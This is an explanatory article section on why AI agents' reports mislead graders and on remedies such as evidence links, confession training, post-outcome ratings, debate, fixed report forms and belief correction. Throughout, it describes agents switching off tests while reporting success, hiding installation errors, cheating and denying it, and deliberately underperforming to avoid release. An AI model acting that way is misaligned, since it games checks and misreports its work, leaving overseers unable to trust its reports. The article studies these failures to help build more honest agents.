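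In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library, and the first version passed the tests. The agent then looked up how the library handles missing points, patched the function, added a test and ran the tests again. Its final status mentioned one passing run. The links showed which run had tested which behavior, so a reviewer could see how much evidence supported the claim.

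Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the links were or whether reviewers caught more mistakes with them. They warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records in view.

Even perfect matching would let some misleading reports through. "The test suite now shows only two failures" would pass because it agrees with the output of the last test run. "Deferred" is hard to mark as false because the record may not show whether anyone intends to return to the test. A search that starts from the report's claims cannot find an omission, since the report makes no claim about the missing fact.

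LEDGER also lets a reviewer start from a changed file and ask whether the agent checked the change, which could lead the reviewer to the switched-off test. A grader therefore has to look both for evidence behind each claim and for important actions that the report leaves out. Looking for omissions requires judging which actions are important. OverclaimBench, the benchmark with unopened files, mostly didn't require that judgment because the agents' task was to review all the files.

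### Leaving the report out of the score

If a program checks the work and nobody grades the report, a misleading report gets no extra reward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how this kind of training affects honesty. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on examples of admitting failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for correct answers.

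The researchers repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the starting model's 68%, so training did not consistently make the models more or less honest. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, and the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. A developer who trains a model once and checks only its success rate could get a model that admits most of its failures or one that admits few, and would not know which.

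Training can also slightly discourage admissions, even though the reward doesn't depend on them. It makes everything in a low-scoring response less likely, and an honest admission of failure appears only in responses that failed. When Feng and colleagues exempted admissions from this penalty in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-up experiments did not show that the exemption made the runs reliably more alike.

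A different penalty did make them more alike. It discouraged the model from drifting from its starting behavior, but only on correctly formatted responses that failed. The penalty reduced task performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and raised it slightly in the seven-billion-parameter models. The method preserves the honesty a model starts with, so it offers little to a developer whose model already hides its failures.

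### Paying for admitted failure

A developer can instead reward admissions directly, as OpenAI did when it trained models on impossible tasks after o3. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues didn't test the same models without that training, so the result doesn't show that the training failed. The tasks also differ, and a model that has learned to recognize an impossible task may not have learned to admit that it stopped early on a possible one. Training on long tasks that agents can finish, but often don't, would match the benchmark more closely.

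It also matters how much an admission earns. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a reward $b$ without any check. The answer "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function really failed. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, the honest answer earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should win when

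$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

They measured $p$ before training and tested this rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. In some runs slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because practice raised $p$ before the model came to bluff almost every time.

Setting the ratio far above the threshold caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, so the reward for finding bugs had taught them to report bugs that weren't there. Starting with a high ratio and lowering it later worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept a model at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92 in three runs. When the same model trained at 0.92 from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps.

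The rule is harder to apply to an agent's own conduct. Suppose that the silent report on the ten tests earns 6.4, and that 80% of the time a grader accepts the agent's evidence that it switched a test off. An accepted admission must then earn more than $6.4/0.8 = 8$, so that admitting it averages just over the 6.4 for silence. But an agent that left every test on and wrote the same two sentences also earns 6.4, because the evaluator can't tell the two silent reports apart. That agent would score higher if it switched a test off and admitted it.

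Bottman and Oblomkov did not have this problem because the bugs were already in the programs, whereas an agent chooses what it does. One solution is to give the full 7 to an agent that proves it has nothing to admit, for example by attaching a list of the tests that ran. Another is to keep the reward for admitting a fault separate from the reward for the work.

### A separate account graded only for honesty

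OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that takes the second route. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession" in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it without losing the points it gained by cheating.

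The model might learn to deceive the confession grader too. In the follow-up post *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the first grader with a fake solution. The fake is more likely to be rewarded. If the model then denies cheating, it may have a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader as well. But it can instead admit the cheating and show how it was done, and a grader can easily confirm one specific fault. As long as the confession grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

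OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became less accurate at judging the letters. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

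Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it failed to confess when it did. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the instruction it had broken, instead of saying it was unsure, as it often had before. Results got worse on one test, which gave models a reason to perform badly on purpose because a high score would stop their release. In most of the confessions that fell short on this test, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. Barak and colleagues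 also note that a model may answer the questions in a confession honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

A confession doesn't change the original report, so someone who reads only the final message is no better informed. Training also still rewards the model for whatever misled the grader of its original answer. Developers could use confessions to find and correct bad behavior, but if they lower the score for the original answer whenever the model confesses, the model again has a reason to hide what it did. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and did not train models with the method at large scale.

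*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two accounts further by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are inactive while the main model works. Confession training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for its work, so it could in theory make the work worse. Training the separate reporter avoids this risk because it cannot change the main model, but for the same reason it cannot make the main model's own report more honest.

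### Rating after the consequences are known

In the simulated shop, the assistant earned high ratings because customers rated it before they found out what they had bought. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the evaluator talk to the assistant, decide whether to buy and learn how the purchase turned out before giving a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

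A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the simulator during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer learned whether the product met the main requirement. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their own main requirement. The benefit score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

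| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

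Judging by results can lead to outcome bias, though some of this bias averages out over many training cases. Suppose people gave the ratings from the replication of the bypass study, 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, however risky the operation was. An operation that kills 8% of patients would average 1.70, and one that kills 20% would average 1.54. The safer operation still scores higher, but 12 more deaths per 100 patients lower the average by only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Training on such ratings could therefore reinforce actions that bring small, frequent benefits at the risk of rare disasters.

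The method also depends on consequences that appear soon. A customer quickly learns whether a vacuum cleaner has the right filter, and the researchers could simulate this from a list of every product's features. When an agent switches off a test, the fault the test would have caught may not surface for months. A simulator that knew only the agent's report would predict that the software works, so it would also need the record of what the agent did. Even then, the rating would reflect how well the software works, not how accurately the agent described it. An agent might get a low rating for a problem it had warned about, or a high one after saying nothing about a problem that happened not to occur.

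### Hearing an opposing account

Another proposal is debate, in which one model defends a report and a second earns a reward for persuading the evaluator that the report is wrong. An evaluator who would not otherwise open the test settings might do so if the opponent quotes the line that switched off the test. As with confessions, confirming one named fault is much easier than searching a whole piece of work for faults. In Greenblatt's experience, AI reviewers missed more cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for, which also suggests that a specific accusation would help.

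The opponent needs access to the record, or it can only argue about the report's wording. It also has its own reason to mislead. It could describe the same switched-off test as "The agent disabled a safety check to hide a defect." An evaluator who hears a slanted account from each side will not necessarily settle on a view between them. Even when the report is accurate, the opponent is rewarded only if it finds something to attack. Rewarding it too generously could produce false accusations, as excessive rewards for bug reports did in the experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov.

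### Fixed forms

A form can include fields for facts that a free report might leave out. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with a visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. The models answered under ordinary instructions, under an added instruction to be open about what they had not done, or with a form that asked for status, evidence, limitation and next action. People rated all 3,600 responses.

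| | Ordinary instructions | Instruction to be open | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that had not happened | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented a detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The form also worked more consistently across models. With the instruction to be open, false claims of success ranged from 0.5% to 20.5%, but with the form no model exceeded 2%. Under ordinary instructions, many of the false claims came from prompts that pushed for a false answer. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and near zero when the prompt was neutral or merely urgent.

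Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so they can't tell which of them helped. The raters could often recognize the form, and the researchers don't report checking whether different raters agreed. Every task involved a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the form also leads agents to deny real successes. The experiment also changed only the instructions, and a model trained for high ratings on completed forms might learn to fill them in misleadingly.

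For grading, a form's main advantage is that it shows when an agent has left something out. If the form includes the question "How many tests did you switch off?", an agent that leaves the field empty has plainly withheld the answer, and one that writes "0" has made a claim that a program can check. The evaluator can then assume the worst about an empty field without being unfair to agents that had no reason to mention the subject. Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect with a strict format that gave agents little room to report failures, which led them to hide failures more often.

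Requiring a number also prevents agents from answering with a word like "deferred". A field for limitations allows such words and could even encourage agents to describe skipped work as a limitation. A form can list only the problems its author expected, so it misses unexpected ones, as confessions do.

### Rating opposite wordings

Even with these changes, an evaluator can still give extra points for favorable wording such as "Seven of ten repaired, up from none", which is accurate and complete. One way to remove those points is to have a second model rewrite every report in a favorable and an unfavorable version, have different evaluators rate the two, and use the average rating in training.

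If the favorable version of the plain report on the ten tests scores 4.5 and the unfavorable one 3.5, the average is 4 whether the agent originally wrote the plain report or the gain report, so searching for better phrases no longer raises its score. This holds even if the two effects differ in size. If favorable wording added 0.5 points and unfavorable wording took away only 0.2, every report would average 0.15 points too high, but an error shared by all reports gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

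Developers could also use the lower of the two ratings, or discard cases where the ratings differ too much. But discarding them would remove many close calls, because wording changes those judgments most.

Lukassen and colleagues removed a simpler bias in the same way, by asking a model judge about two answers in both orders and averaging the results. Wording is harder to reverse than order, because the rewriting model may drop a fact, add one or make a vague sentence precise. Rewriting also can't restore what the agent left out. Both versions of "I repaired seven tests. Two still fail" omit the switched-off test, so both would still earn about 6.4. The evaluators also never see the agent's own wording, so the agent loses any reward for writing clearly.

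### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Developers could instead keep the evaluators' ratings and correct them afterward. Suppose an evaluator rates a silent report 2.4 points above one that admits a test is off. If the developer knows the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent report means every test is on, then 2.4 points is 80% of the difference in value between work with every test on and work with one off. The full difference is therefore $2.4/0.8 = 3$ points, which matches the work's actual values of 7 and 4. If the record is available during training, developers can then subtract 3 points whenever a test is off.

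Lang and colleagues worked out when such a correction is possible. Let $G$ list the true value of everything that might happen, and let the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ hold the evaluator's beliefs, so that $\mathbf{B}G$ gives the expected value the evaluator assigns to each observation. Their Theorem 5.2 covers the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of $\mathbf{B}$. Even then, the comparisons fit every set of values of the form

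$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

Here $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect training. $G'$ is any change in values that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that the evaluator's beliefs cancel out. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true values up to the constant.

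The ambiguity causes a problem in the CUDA installation example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Comparisons can therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. That average could combine a very high value for succeeding with errors hidden and a low value for succeeding openly. An agent trained on those values would hide errors.

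Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors and was overrated by the same 1.5 points on average. In another example, some values that fitted the comparisons perfectly led to worse behavior than training on the uncorrected ratings.

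Nobody knows exactly what a real evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ cause only small errors in the values. With the ten tests, a developer who assumed 78% confidence instead of 80% would estimate a difference of 3.08 points instead of 3. But beliefs differ between people, and people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex task. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them.

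The correction also assumes that ratings depend only on beliefs. In the earlier example, the word "deferred" left the evaluator 50% confident and added half a point for its wording, so that report received 2 points more than the plain one. A developer who knew about the 50% but not the half point would calculate a difference of $2/0.5 = 4$ points, which is 1 point more than the actual difference.

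### Missing information and wording

Most of these changes deal with missing information, and few reduce the evaluator's response to wording.

| Change | Missing information | Response to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the record | Supplies it, if the grader also looks for omissions | Unchanged |
| Paying for admissions | Supplies faults that the agent admits | Unchanged |
| Separate honesty account | Supplies faults that the agent recognizes and the questions cover | Unchanged for the main report |
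| Rating after consequences | Supplies results that appear in time | May matter less, but luck matters more |
| Opposing account | Supplies faults that the opponent finds | Sets one slant against another |
| Fixed form | Supplies answers to the listed questions | Leaves less room for wording |
| Opposite wordings | Supplies none | Cancels much of it |
| Correcting for beliefs | Allows for it without supplying it | Unchanged, and can distort the correction |

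Giving evaluators more information about the work can also limit the damage from wording. In the earlier calculation for the best of 100 attempts, wording contributed 0.71 points to the winning score when differences in the work barely affected the ratings, but only 0.22 points when those differences affected the ratings strongly. So a developer who can make only one change will usually gain more from showing evaluators the work.

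That benefit disappears when all attempts are equally good, because the evaluator then has no reason to prefer one, even with the full record. Rating opposite wordings would help most on such tasks.
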